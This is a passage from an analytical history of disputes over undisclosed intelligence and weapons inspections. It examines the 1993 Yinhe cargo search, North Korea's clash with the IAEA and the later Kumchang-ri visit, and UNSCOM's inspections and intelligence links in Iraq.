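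China therefore learned which ship was under suspicion, what it was supposed to be carrying and where the cargo was going. An American naval officer soon named both chemicals in public. But the United States kept its evidence secret and did not reveal who had supplied it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, the State Department's spokesman, Mike McCurry, referred only to "a number of credible sources" even after the search. The charge was still precise enough for anyone with access to the cargo to check.

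### Closed ports and a public quarrel

The United States first asked China privately to turn the ship around. China made the dispute public over the weekend of 7–8 August, when an assistant foreign minister accused American forces of bullying and denied that the cargo broke international law on chemical weapons. He did not say what the cargo was, but the Foreign Ministry later described it as stationery, metals and machine parts, to be unloaded at Dubai and sent on to Iran.

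The United States had no legal authority to board the ship on the high seas. McCurry said the shipment clearly violated international agreements, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China had signed in January, was not yet in force. American diplomats pressured the ports instead. The United Arab Emirates refused to let the ship dock at Dubai, as Richards (1993) reported in *US thwarts 'suspicious' cargo ship*, and other Gulf states also turned it away, apparently to stay out of the quarrel. Richards wrote that American warships had not allowed the ship past the Strait of Hormuz, but the Clinton administration said the navy had not interfered.

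China would have had grounds for complaint even if the United States had published accurate proof of the cargo. The United States was enforcing a treaty that had not yet taken effect, and it had no right to board the ship. Any anger in China may have come as much from this as from the missing evidence.

By mid-August the two governments were discussing whether a neutral third party could board the ship. Tkacik recalls that China had at first refused an inspection, because the ship was sovereign and Beijing had given its word. On 18 August, The Independent's *Peking offer* (1993) reported that President Jiang Zemin had denied the charge to American congressmen and that China was offering to let the cargo be checked in Dubai.

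This offer was evidence that the ship was not carrying the chemicals, because a government that knew they had been loaded would have had little reason to accept a search unless it had already got rid of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) suggested that American intelligence might have made a mistake, that the crew might have unloaded or dumped the chemicals, or that the search might yet prove the Americans right.

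### The search at Dammam

Saudi Arabia, which was on friendly terms with both governments and had bought Chinese missiles a few years earlier, offered to act as the neutral party. Under the agreement, the *Yinhe* would dock at the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi and Chinese officials would examine the cargo under Saudi direction, with American experts advising. American officials avoided calling this a deal because Beijing held that Chinese shipping was not open to negotiation with the United States. China could therefore accept the search without conceding that Washington had a right to demand one.

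The inspection began on 28 August, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012). Tkacik says the Americans, including about 23 people from the CIA, went straight to the suspect container and found toys, ballpoint pens and other harmless goods. On 2 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the Iran-bound cargo contained neither chemical. McCurry replied that the search needed several more days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says*, it was still unclear whether the inspectors had opened all 600 containers or only the 24 to 26 thought to be going to Iran.

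The inspectors eventually searched all 600 containers. On 4 September the State Department acknowledged that they had found no evidence of the chemicals, and representatives of the three governments signed a certificate to that effect. The result was hard to dispute because the search was so thorough. If the inspectors had opened only the suspect container, the Americans could have argued that the chemicals were in another one, and if Chinese officials had searched alone, few people in Washington would have believed them. Even the Los Angeles Times editorial *An 'Oops' Episode, but a Correct Policy*, which supported the American effort, accepted the finding.

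The United States achieved this without identifying any source. A search by a third country avoids much of the disclosure dilemma, because inspectors can test the charge without examining the intelligence behind it. This works only if the charge is about something inspectors can find and recognise. The two chemicals met that condition, although Chinese customs officers might not have known what they were for.

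### How the intelligence could have been wrong

The inspection at Dammam could not establish what had been loaded at Dalian. Some American officials still believed the original report and suggested that the crew had dumped the chemicals or moved them to another ship at night. They offered no evidence, and *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light*, a commentary in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, pointed out that their own surveillance counted against them. One official told the Los Angeles Times that nobody can track a ship minute by minute. That is true, but tens of tons of chemicals would have been hard to remove from containers packed so tightly that customs officers could not open the doors.

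The Los Angeles Times editorial raised the possibility that China had planted the report to embarrass the United States, and Tkacik never ruled it out, but neither gave any evidence for it. Tkacik thought it just as possible that the report was wrong through bad luck, because a container had not reached the right place at the right time.

Di Hua, a Stanford researcher who had been a senior engineer in China's missile programme, gave a fuller account in February 1994. Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says* summarises the account, which he said came from sources in China. According to Hua, the chemicals were on the ship's original loading list, but Chinese customs prohibited their export. The government learned of the shipment only when it intercepted an American agent's report to Washington. The Chinese then removed the chemicals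 before the ship sailed and assumed that the agent would send a correction. Hua denied that the affair was a planned sting.

Hua did not name his sources, so his account is hard to check. It would explain the confidence of the American reports and China's willingness to allow a search. It fits less well with what a source familiar with China's position told the Los Angeles Times, that Beijing had needed time to find out what the ship was carrying. Officials who had removed the chemicals in July would already have known, although one ministry may not have told another. An outsider can reject the dumping theory with some confidence but cannot choose between Hua's account and a plain mistake.

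If Hua was right that China was already intercepting at least some of the agent's reports, the secrecy also protected less than the Americans supposed. Hua argued that Washington should have raised the matter privately before the ship left, and Tkacik's account of the delay supports this criticism. American officials waited because they feared China would get rid of the evidence, but removing the chemicals in port would have kept them from Iran, which was the stated American aim. The officials seem to have wanted to catch the exporter as well as stop the export. Hua also blamed Washington for making the quarrel public, but newspapers at the time reported that China had done so first.

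### An apology refused

McCurry called the inconvenience "unfortunate" and thanked the Chinese and Saudi governments for their help, but he did not apologise. China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. COSCO, the state-run company that owned the ship, claimed $12.93 million for lost revenue and damage to its reputation, and threatened legal action. The State Department replied that it had told China before the search that it would accept no financial liability.

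The search established the facts about the cargo, but the two governments had not agreed on what the accuser would owe if it was wrong. This may be the main fault in an otherwise sound procedure. An accuser that wants a target to accept such a search again could settle in advance what it will say and pay if the inspectors find nothing.

*People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, accused Washington in a front-page editorial of pressuring sovereign states with unfounded intelligence, and compared it to someone who lifts a rock and drops it on his own feet. The Foreign Ministry mocked the United States as a "self-styled world cop". Both accused Washington of arrogance and carelessness more than of a plot to weaken China. But Beijing deeply resented the timing, because it was bidding for the 2000 Olympic Games and the vote was due on 23 September.

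The Chinese government soon used the error in another dispute. In late August the United States had imposed trade sanctions on China for allegedly exporting M-11 missile parts to Pakistan. Chinese officials and journalists described the two accusations in the same terms to suggest that if American intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could be wrong about the missiles. Tkacik complained that China continued to cite the *Yinhe* whenever the United States raised such intelligence.

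One error justifies only a modest loss of trust if the public knows how earlier charges turned out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer knows of ten earlier American charges, of which nine proved correct. The *Yinhe* makes it nine out of eleven, so the success rate falls from 90% to 82%. When the evidence stays secret, however, the public seldom learns which charges were right. The *Yinhe* may be the only American charge it has seen tested, in which case the only result it knows is a failure.

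Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, worried that the embarrassment would make American officials too cautious to act on good information. But one senior official told the Los Angeles Times that he did not care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because what mattered was that other countries noticed America was ready to act.

Relations between the two governments nevertheless began to recover quickly. Even before the search ended, an American official had said that Washington was open to negotiating over the missile sanctions, and China's spokesman had called for dialogue. In his 2016 book *China's Crisis Behavior*, the political scientist Kai He writes that hardliners and some military officers criticised Jiang for a weak reaction, but he credits Jiang's accommodating approach with helping to improve relations. Jiang's government had condemned the United States loudly and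 then sought better terms with it. Weiss and Dafoe's experiments suggest that Chinese citizens will tolerate this combination. The inspection left the grievance intact, and relations recovered because of diplomacy instead.

### Anger at the time and anger in memory

The newspaper reports of August and September 1993 show that the Chinese government was angry, or wanted to appear so. They quote ministries, spokesmen and the party press, but no opinion polls or ordinary citizens. The Hong Kong commentary shows that ridicule of American intelligence extended beyond the mainland, and Hua said that other Asian countries joined in the criticism. We cannot tell from these sources how strongly ordinary people in mainland China felt about the ship.

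Scholars have described the incident's wider effect mostly in retrospect. In 1998, Guangqiu Xu connected it with the rise of anti-American nationalism in China during the 1990s. Joseph Fewsmith of Boston University told a congressional hearing in April 2001 that people repeatedly cited it as a case of American bullying. Joseph Cheng and King-lun Ngok argued in 2004 that Chinese officials and the public had seen it as an example of American hegemony. They thought this view had shaped the response to the 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan island.

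This is better evidence of a lasting memory than of a wave of public anger in 1993. Other grievances followed the search. Beijing narrowly lost the Olympic vote to Sydney within weeks, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, so it is impossible to say how much of the decade's nationalism came from the Yinhe search.

Chinese media have since retold the incident as a story about satellite navigation. In this version, the United States denied the *Yinhe* signals from its Global Positioning System (GPS), the ship lost its way, and the humiliation convinced China that it needed its own system, now called BeiDou. Some reports link the incident to a letter in which Sun Jiadong, a leading satellite engineer, and Shen Rongjun, a defence technology official, proposed the project.

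There are good reasons to doubt the claim that the United States cut off the ship's GPS. The reports in the Los Angeles Times and The Independent during the dispute describe warships, aircraft and closed ports but do not mention navigation, and neither do the Chinese complaints they quote. Later accounts differ on whether the United States jammed the ship's receiver or switched off the signal in that part of the sea. GPS satellites broadcast the same civilian signal to every receiver in view, so the United States could not have switched it off for only one ship. It could have jammed the signal locally, and the lack of newspaper coverage does not rule that out. But the closed ports are enough to explain why the ship spent 24 days at sea, by Hua's count.

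The incident also had less to do with BeiDou than the story implies. In the 1980s, Chinese engineers had already proposed a two-satellite navigation system, and China, as a large military power, had obvious reasons not to depend on an American one. The incident may still have helped the project's supporters win approval in 1994.

This retelling has changed the grievance. In 1993 China complained that the United States had accused it falsely, and an apology would have partly answered that complaint. In the later story, the problem was China's reliance on a technology the United States controlled, which an apology could not change. The same argument for self-reliance came up again in the disputes over Chinese technology firms.

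### A quieter search a few months later

In December 1993 another ship, the German-owned *Asian Senator*, reached Saudi Arabia with cargo from China. Inspectors found illegal chemicals on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China*. Despite the false accusation that summer, China cooperated fully with the investigation, according to American officials, and there was no diplomatic confrontation.

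Quiet diplomacy may not be the only reason for the calmer response. The ship was not Chinese, the inspectors had found the chemicals, and American officials said they had no indication that the Chinese authorities knew about the shipment. Any of these differences could also explain it. The last is the easiest for a sender to reproduce, since a government can admit that a private firm broke the rules without admitting that it lied itself.

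China also tightened its own rules over the next few years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative records new regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and wider export controls in 1998. The treaty probably explains most of these changes, but resentment over the *Yinhe* evidently did not prevent them. China's public language stayed combative. When in May 1997 the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese entities for allegedly supplying Iran with chemicals and equipment, the Foreign Ministry called the sanctions "totally groundless".

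The restriction on the *Yinhe* lasted only a few weeks and did not halt any programme that China could have continued in secret. American officials kept alleging that Chinese firms were supplying chemicals to Iran. But they had voiced similar suspicions about Chinese chemical exports since at least 1990, so anger over the *Yinhe* cannot have started the alleged trade.

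## North Korea and the satellite pictures, 1992–1999

In February 1993 the IAEA told its governing board that North Korea had probably made plutonium it had not declared, and supported the charge with American satellite pictures. Unlike the *Yinhe* charge, this one came from an international body that also had its own measurements. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. Inspections began only in 1992, and within a year North Korea announced it was leaving the treaty.

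### The mismatch between plutonium and waste

A nuclear reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Chemists can dissolve the used fuel and separate out the plutonium. This process is called reprocessing, and it leaves radioactive waste. Plutonium has several isotopes (variants with different atomic weights), and their proportions depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should therefore match.

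In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had only once reprocessed fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear centre about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. It said this was a 1990 experiment on damaged fuel rods, which yielded about 90 grams of plutonium. Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), the opening chapter of a history that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci co-wrote, estimates that 30 kilograms would make about five warheads. On that estimate, 90 grams is less than 2% of what one bomb needs.

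The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and by July the results conflicted with North Korea's declaration. In April 1993, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that did not match (IAEA 1993). Somewhere there should be waste that matched the declared plutonium, and plutonium that matched the declared waste. The samples also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times, but they could not show how much plutonium was missing. Blix said it might be grams or kilograms.

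North Korea apparently agreed to the sampling without realising how much it would reveal. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American government laboratory, the IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that the agency's work in Iraq had greatly improved its technical methods. The results are more trustworthy because the government had little reason to tamper with the material beforehand, but it may have felt tricked when it later found out what the sampling could show.

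North Korea gave an innocent explanation in a memorandum from its atomic energy department, which its ambassador to the United Nations circulated in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1995). The department claimed that the inspectors had used average figures when they should have made a separate calculation for the damaged rods. It also claimed that the odd waste came from an experiment in 1975, when scientists poured the leftover solution into the waste tank. The second claim is hard to accept as it stands. The inspectors had sampled waste at a reprocessing plant that was still unfinished in 1992, and North Korean officials had told Blix that they built the plant after the experiments of the 1970s. Someone could have moved the old solution there later, but the department did not describe any such transfer.

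The inspectors were wrong about some things. Blix acknowledged that some minor discrepancies had gone away, and Brookings adds that North Korea's explanations for some others made sense but did not change the overall finding. The IAEA chose to "express certainty" about its analysis, as one official put it, because North Korea could use any admitted error to cast doubt on the rest. American officials would hide their doubts about the *Yinhe* in much the same way that summer. But the IAEA gave North Korea a list of the main discrepancies, which the government could answer one by one.

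### The pictures and the closed meeting

The inspectors looked for the missing waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. According to Blix, each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The roughly six kilograms in one warhead would leave about 1,200 cubic metres, enough to fill about half an Olympic swimming pool.

Satellites had photographed two suspect sites at Yongbyon. One was a building near the reprocessing plant. IAEA officials who visited it in September 1992 saw only a single storey containing military equipment, but pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now hid. At the other site, North Koreans had buried what looked like a waste store, removed the road to it, and planted trees and shrubs. Its layout resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the inspectors already knew.

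The IAEA first asked for an informal visit. When that failed, Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The IAEA's agreement with North Korea allowed such an inspection if the country had supplied inadequate information, but the agency had never used this power to enter an undeclared site. Perricos says people had been reluctant to use it because a special inspection implies suspicion.

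CIA analysts fought the State Department to keep the pictures secret. The CIA's director, Robert Gates, authorised the disclosure to strengthen the case, and the incoming Clinton administration upheld his decision. On 22 February IAEA officials showed the pictures to the 35 governments on the agency's board in a closed session. The IAEA had never used a member state's intelligence so graphically. The audience included Libya, which was known to want nuclear weapons, so the analysts had good reason to worry about who would learn from the pictures.

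Blix said the session was closed because the presentation included confidential material from the inspections. The public could not see the evidence, but the North Korean government knew the main parts of it. The weekend before, Blix had warned its atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, that the board would see the pictures. North Korean delegates replied to the charge at the meeting, and their government knew enough about the slides to call them forgeries.

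On 25 February the board, without a vote, called on North Korea to grant access to both sites. To win China's support, the board allowed a month, so that North Korea could comply after an American military exercise had ended, and did not insist on a special inspection. The United States had shown some of its intelligence to governments well outside its circle of allies, and none of them blocked the resolution. This result cannot be attributed to the pictures alone, because the board also heard about the samples.

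### Why North Korea said it was leaving

North Korea had already said in January that it was keeping inspectors out because the sites were military and the IAEA had used information from a third party. Its envoy in Geneva, Ri Tcheul, then warned that further demands could end the country's cooperation, according to The Independent.

On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces the announcement in full. North Korea's two main grounds were Team Spirit, a large annual exercise by American and South Korean forces that it called a rehearsal for nuclear war, and the board's resolution. It claimed that the inspectors were relying on intelligence "fabricated by the United States, a belligerent party". It said that giving way would "legitimize the espionage acts by the United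 States" and that Washington would demand the opening of one military site after another. Four days later Choi accused Blix of joining a plot to disarm North Korea and strangle its socialist system.

This story of a foreign plot also contained ordinary complaints about security. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Kang Sok Chu, a deputy foreign minister, said North Korea had joined the treaty to get American nuclear weapons out of South Korea. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush had announced their withdrawal, and South Korea's president had said that none remained. North Korea dismissed both statements as a trick and wanted to inspect the American bases, though it refused to allow a check on its own claim.

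Leaving the treaty was a form of open refusal. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are at stake, but no state had ever done so. According to *North Korea* in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June. The notice would have expired the next day. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003.

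If the IAEA read the pictures correctly, the government had buried one site and disguised the other before it publicly refused to let anyone take samples. A target may therefore hide what it has done and also openly refuse inspection.

### Was secrecy a cause or an excuse?

North Korea became less willing to admit inspectors as it learned more about the evidence, the opposite of what one would expect if secrecy had caused the refusal. In September 1992 it let IAEA officials into the building. In January 1993, after the agency explained the mismatch and named both sites, North Korea refused access. It announced its withdrawal after receiving the list of discrepancies and responding to the pictures before the board. Pressure increased along with disclosure, so this sequence does not prove that disclosure made matters worse, but it gives little reason to think that more disclosure would have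 opened the sites.

Besides the satellite pictures, North Korea rejected evidence from samples that it had willingly handed over from its own plant. The plutonium and the waste did not match, and that would have been true even if every picture had been forged. An IAEA team explained in January that the samples had raised the doubts and that the agency could not then ignore other information about where the waste might be.

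North Korea's objection to the source of the intelligence deserves more weight than its objection to the secrecy. The Korean War had ended in an armistice without a peace treaty, so North Korea could reasonably fear that inspectors would help the United States map its defences. Publishing the pictures would not have answered this objection, which was about who had taken them. According to Pak's memorandum, non-nuclear states on the IAEA's board had voted down the use of such intelligence in 1991 and 1992. This is North Korea's account, and the board's resolution of February 1993 shows that its members were by then prepared to act on such evidence.

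But North Korea had a chance to protect genuine military secrets. On 19 March Blix offered to discuss arrangements that would reduce its security concerns while still allowing samples. Choi replied on 30 March that special inspections could not be discussed. According to a later IAEA report, Blix made a similar offer on 8 April and received no response. If North Korea had been worried only about its military secrets, it would probably have explored the offer.

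Team Spirit seems to explain the timing of North Korea's refusal better than the refusal itself. The United States and South Korea had cancelled the exercise in 1992, and the American ambassador in Seoul called the decision to resume it one of the biggest mistakes of American policy towards Korea. American officials expected the dispute to ease after the exercise, but North Korea kept barring inspectors from the two sites. In February 1994 it accepted inspections of its seven declared installations, but *N. Korea Agrees to Inspection of 7 Nuclear Sites* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that the deal still left out the two undeclared ones.

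Declassified American records suggest other motives. *North Korea and the United States* (Wampler, 2005) summarises a CIA analysis from 18 March 1993, six days after the announcement. The CIA thought that North Korea's leaders equated compromise with surrender and saw foreign pressure as a personal test of their legitimacy. In February, Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, had suggested that the leaders expected everyone to be satisfied once they accepted inspections, and that they could not find a way out after the IAEA caught them in a deception. Both explanations are guesses by an opposing government, but they fit North Korea's decision to open its plant in 1992 and its refusal to go further when the results came back.

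North Korea's demands in negotiations support this view. South Korea released its diplomatic files on the crisis after 30 years, and Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's NPT Withdrawal Declaration Triggers US-South Korea 'Emergency'* describes what North Korea wanted from Washington. In June 1993 it sought a joint statement that included American support for Korean unification and a promise not to interfere in its internal affairs. In July it asked for help replacing its reactors with a different type. In September Choi told Blix in a letter, which the United Nations circulated, that the nuclear dispute was a political issue. None of these demands was for a fuller look at the evidence.

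Nautilus Institute's *North Korean Decision-Making Processes Regarding the Nuclear Issue* describes how North Korea repeatedly swung between cooperation and defiance from 1992 to early 1994. The American intelligence was as secret when North Korea announced its withdrawal as when it suspended that withdrawal, so secrecy cannot explain the change. The regime may have sincerely resented being judged on an enemy's intelligence, but it mainly used the secrecy to justify a refusal it had other reasons to make.

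### What the public heard

There were no free opinion polls to show whether ordinary North Koreans believed in the foreign plot. On 8 March Kim Jong Il, the son and chosen successor of the country's leader, Kim Il Sung, ordered the country into a state of "semi-war". The next day 100,000 people attended a rally in Pyongyang and marched with banners that called for unity around the supreme commander. The government ordered a night-time blackout and began jamming Japanese radio broadcasts in Korean. But the government had enough control to gather a crowd that size whatever people thought. Kim's order was also about Team Spirit and did not mention the IAEA.

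The government also changed its message quickly. At the start of 1993 it had been preparing the population for better relations with the United States and South Korea, and Kim Il Sung's New Year address avoided direct criticism of either. The Foreign Ministry made its quarrel with the IAEA public only after the two allies confirmed Team Spirit in late January. This sequence makes it unlikely that an angry public pushed the leaders into leaving the treaty, so a government can evidently refuse openly without popular pressure.

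Wampler also summarises a State Department intelligence paper from December 1996, which judged that North Koreans blamed their food shortage on ancient imperialist designs against their country rather than on their government. If that is right, the charge of a foreign plot fitted what people already believed. But the American analysts could not survey North Koreans either. In 2003 KCNA, the state news agency, was still describing the 1993 crisis as an American creation.

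### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In October 1994 North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for oil and new reactors. Four years later, American officials suspected that it was breaking the deal at a huge underground site near the village of Kumchang-ri, 40 kilometres from Yongbyon. Kenneth Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, thought that people in American intelligence had leaked the charge to influence policy. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, an essay from the time, he pointed out that North Korea put many kinds of facility underground, as he had seen on his visits. He wanted the United States to demand a visit before drawing conclusions.

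North Korea denied that the site was nuclear and asked for $300 million to let anyone in. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, which uses another spelling of the name, says North Korean officials at first described the site as a food store. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, they also said it served national security. After four rounds of talks, the two governments reached an agreement on 16 March 1999. North Korea dropped its demand for cash, and the United States promised a pilot project to help it grow potatoes.

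North Korea also received 600,000 tons of food through the World Food Programme and other organisations, worth about $300 million, the amount it had first demanded. The United States insisted that its food aid was humanitarian and not a payment for access. North Korea could easily have seen it as payment, and the arrangement allowed both governments to deny that they had given way.

Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's report, which says the North Koreans cooperated well. The visitors measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, crossing them several times at their own pace. They found a large set of tunnels, nearly all still bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the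 State Department concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing.

The visit did not settle what North Korea had meant to build. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reported a State Department spokesman as saying that construction had not reached the stage where visitors would expect to see nuclear equipment. Critics argued that North Korea could still convert the site. But the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reported that an American team returned a year later and found the tunnels unchanged. The site's discovery may have led North Korea to abandon a nuclear plan, or there may never have been one.

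The IAEA's 1993 charge was much stronger than the later one about Kumchang-ri. The agency had physical samples that contradicted a precise North Korean declaration, and the satellite pictures showed it where to look for an explanation. The suspicion about Kumchang-ri concerned the purpose of an unfinished excavation, which is difficult to judge from outside. North Korea denied both charges, so its denials did not help outsiders tell which was stronger.

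North Korea kept inspectors away from the sites where measurements suggested they would find something. In 1993 it said that opening a military site would legitimise American espionage, but in 1999 it let Americans with video cameras into tunnels that were empty. It could therefore set aside its objection to a hostile state's intelligence when it had little to hide and something to gain.

The Americans visited Kumchang-ri by invitation after months of bargaining, whereas the IAEA claimed a right to enter Yongbyon and could not offer food or diplomatic recognition in return. Days before North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, a South Korean envoy, Gong Ro Myung, proposed in Washington that the United States grant the North another high-level meeting. William Clark, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, told him that this would send the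 wrong signal.

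## Iraq, the UN inspectors and their intelligence links, 1981–2004

Iraq quarrelled with weapons inspectors for most of the 1990s, and in 2003 an American-led army overthrew its government and captured its files, including recordings of President Saddam Hussein's private meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what Iraqi leaders told the world with what they told each other and what they were hiding, which nobody can do for North Korea. Iraq's vocal resistance to inspections and its secret weapons work mostly happened at different times. It came closest to a bomb around 1990, through a secret programme that the IAEA's routine inspections had failed to detect, and it broke with the inspectors in 1998, when it had little left to hide.

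### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor complex that France had supplied to Iraq. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA was monitoring the reactors. Two days later Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction.

Saddam responded by hiding the work. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a 2025 book chapter by the political scientist Reid Pauly, says he told his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. This ruled out plutonium and large centrifuge plants, so they made the most progress enriching uranium with electromagnets. The method first worked in January 1986, and by 1987 a special group was designing a bomb. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* says that Saddam increased the number of scientists and the funding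 tenfold. Israeli intelligence began to hear of the secret enrichment only in 1989.

The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructed this history from Iraqi sources. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that Israel's 1981 raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021), US State Department analysts judged that the raid may have done more harm than good and correctly predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors.

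Saddam's ambition predated the raid, however. He had ordered his scientists to explore a weapons option in 1979, and Iraq was already at war with Iran when the Israeli aircraft came. Braut-Hegghammer presents evidence that the raid turned a loose exploration into an organised secret effort. No one can know how far Iraq would have gone without the raid.

A military strike also differs from a restriction, which lets the target avoid a penalty by obeying. Israel made no public threat before it attacked, so Iraq had no demand to comply with. A government that has just been bombed also has a practical reason to hide its next laboratory, whatever its people feel. Iraq's secrecy after 1981 is therefore better evidence of fear of another raid than of nationalist anger.

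### What the inspectors could demand

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled nuclear matters, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

These inspectors had far more power than those the IAEA sent to North Korea. As the Arms Control Association explains, Iraq had to declare all its weapons programmes and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors considered necessary. They would check the declarations and report to the Security Council, which would decide whether to lift the trade embargo. The resolution also allowed the use of force.

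Iraq had to prove that it had no banned weapons left, which is difficult for any government and especially for one that has destroyed its own records. In most disputes over undisclosed evidence, by contrast, the target wants to see the proof behind a particular charge.

### Admitting what the inspectors already knew

Right after the war Saddam ordered work on centrifuges to resume, but when Resolution 687 threatened renewed force, he decided instead to destroy the weapons and conceal that many had ever existed. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons programmes, advised him to declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew. According to a CIA review that Pauly quotes, in 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared items, along with the records that could have proved their destruction. At Rashdiya, Iraq's centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building, removed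 the topsoil and built an exact replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

Inspectors learned more when they showed the Iraqis their evidence. When they did so in 1991, Iraq admitted that it had planned a centrifuge plant at Al-Furat and revealed a nuclear weapons research site at Al-Atheer. Even then, it let the inspectors destroy eight buildings at Al-Atheer rather than give a better account of their purpose. Pauly argues that Iraqi leaders expected any new revelation to bring more punishment, but thought they lost little by admitting what the inspectors already knew.

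This is a reason to disclose evidence even to a government that will never admit the sender is right. The Iraqi case also contrasts with that of North Korea, which became less cooperative as it learned more about the evidence. Iraq was under an embargo and a threat of force, and it already had inspectors on its territory, so it probably had more to lose by denying what they could prove.

Yet Iraq made its fullest disclosure when it did not know how much the inspectors knew. On 7 August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan, where he talked to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. Officials in Baghdad were unsure what he would reveal, so they listed the programmes he knew about and admitted to all of them. They also tried to blame the concealment on Kamil alone by locking boxes of documents, microfiches and centrifuge parts in a henhouse on his chicken farm, then hinting that the inspectors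 should look there.

Pauly treats this as another case in which shared knowledge led to concessions. But an accused government that cannot see the file against it may also confess to things that are not in it, and some of Iraq's admissions about biological weapons surprised the UN. Iraq made these admissions because it knew exactly who the informant was and how much he could have seen. An anonymous source would probably have frightened the Iraqis less.

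According to the CIA review, Iraq's disclosures strengthened the Western view that it was a skilled deceiver that confessed only when caught. UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden the programmes, and asked to enter more military sites and Saddam's palaces. Iraqi leaders took this as proof that the weapons issue was a pretext for overthrowing them.

### Spies among the inspectors

UNSCOM depended on governments for spy-plane photographs, listening equipment and many of its experts. In 1996 and 1997 its inspectors carried commercial scanners that picked up the coded radio messages of Saddam's closest security forces. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

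UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation, which was meant to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. But the people hiding the weapons also belonged to Saddam's inner circle, so information about the concealment could easily reveal information about that circle too. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) quotes American officials who called such intelligence a by-product of the inspections and denied that it was part of an effort to overthrow Saddam.

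Gellman (1999) then reported in the Washington Post on a separate operation that UNSCOM had not authorised. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites with cameras, and at first its inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside them to intercept the Iraqi army's ordinary communications. These communications were valuable to American military planners but had little to do with forbidden weapons. American officials knew that discovery could discredit the inspections, but they thought discovery unlikely and the risk worth taking.

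The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker than that for the scanners, which the American government confirmed. Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. But the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat their earlier denials. Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler, privately said that if the story was true, both men had been "played for suckers".

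Iraq's story of a foreign plot was therefore partly true, since the United States had used the inspections to spy on it. This did not mean the inspectors had invented the weapons charge. Gellman concluded that Iraq had been hiding arms while the United States exploited the search for them.

Iraq also claimed that disarmament would not end the sanctions, and American officials gave it good reason to think so. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that made Saddam's removal official American policy.

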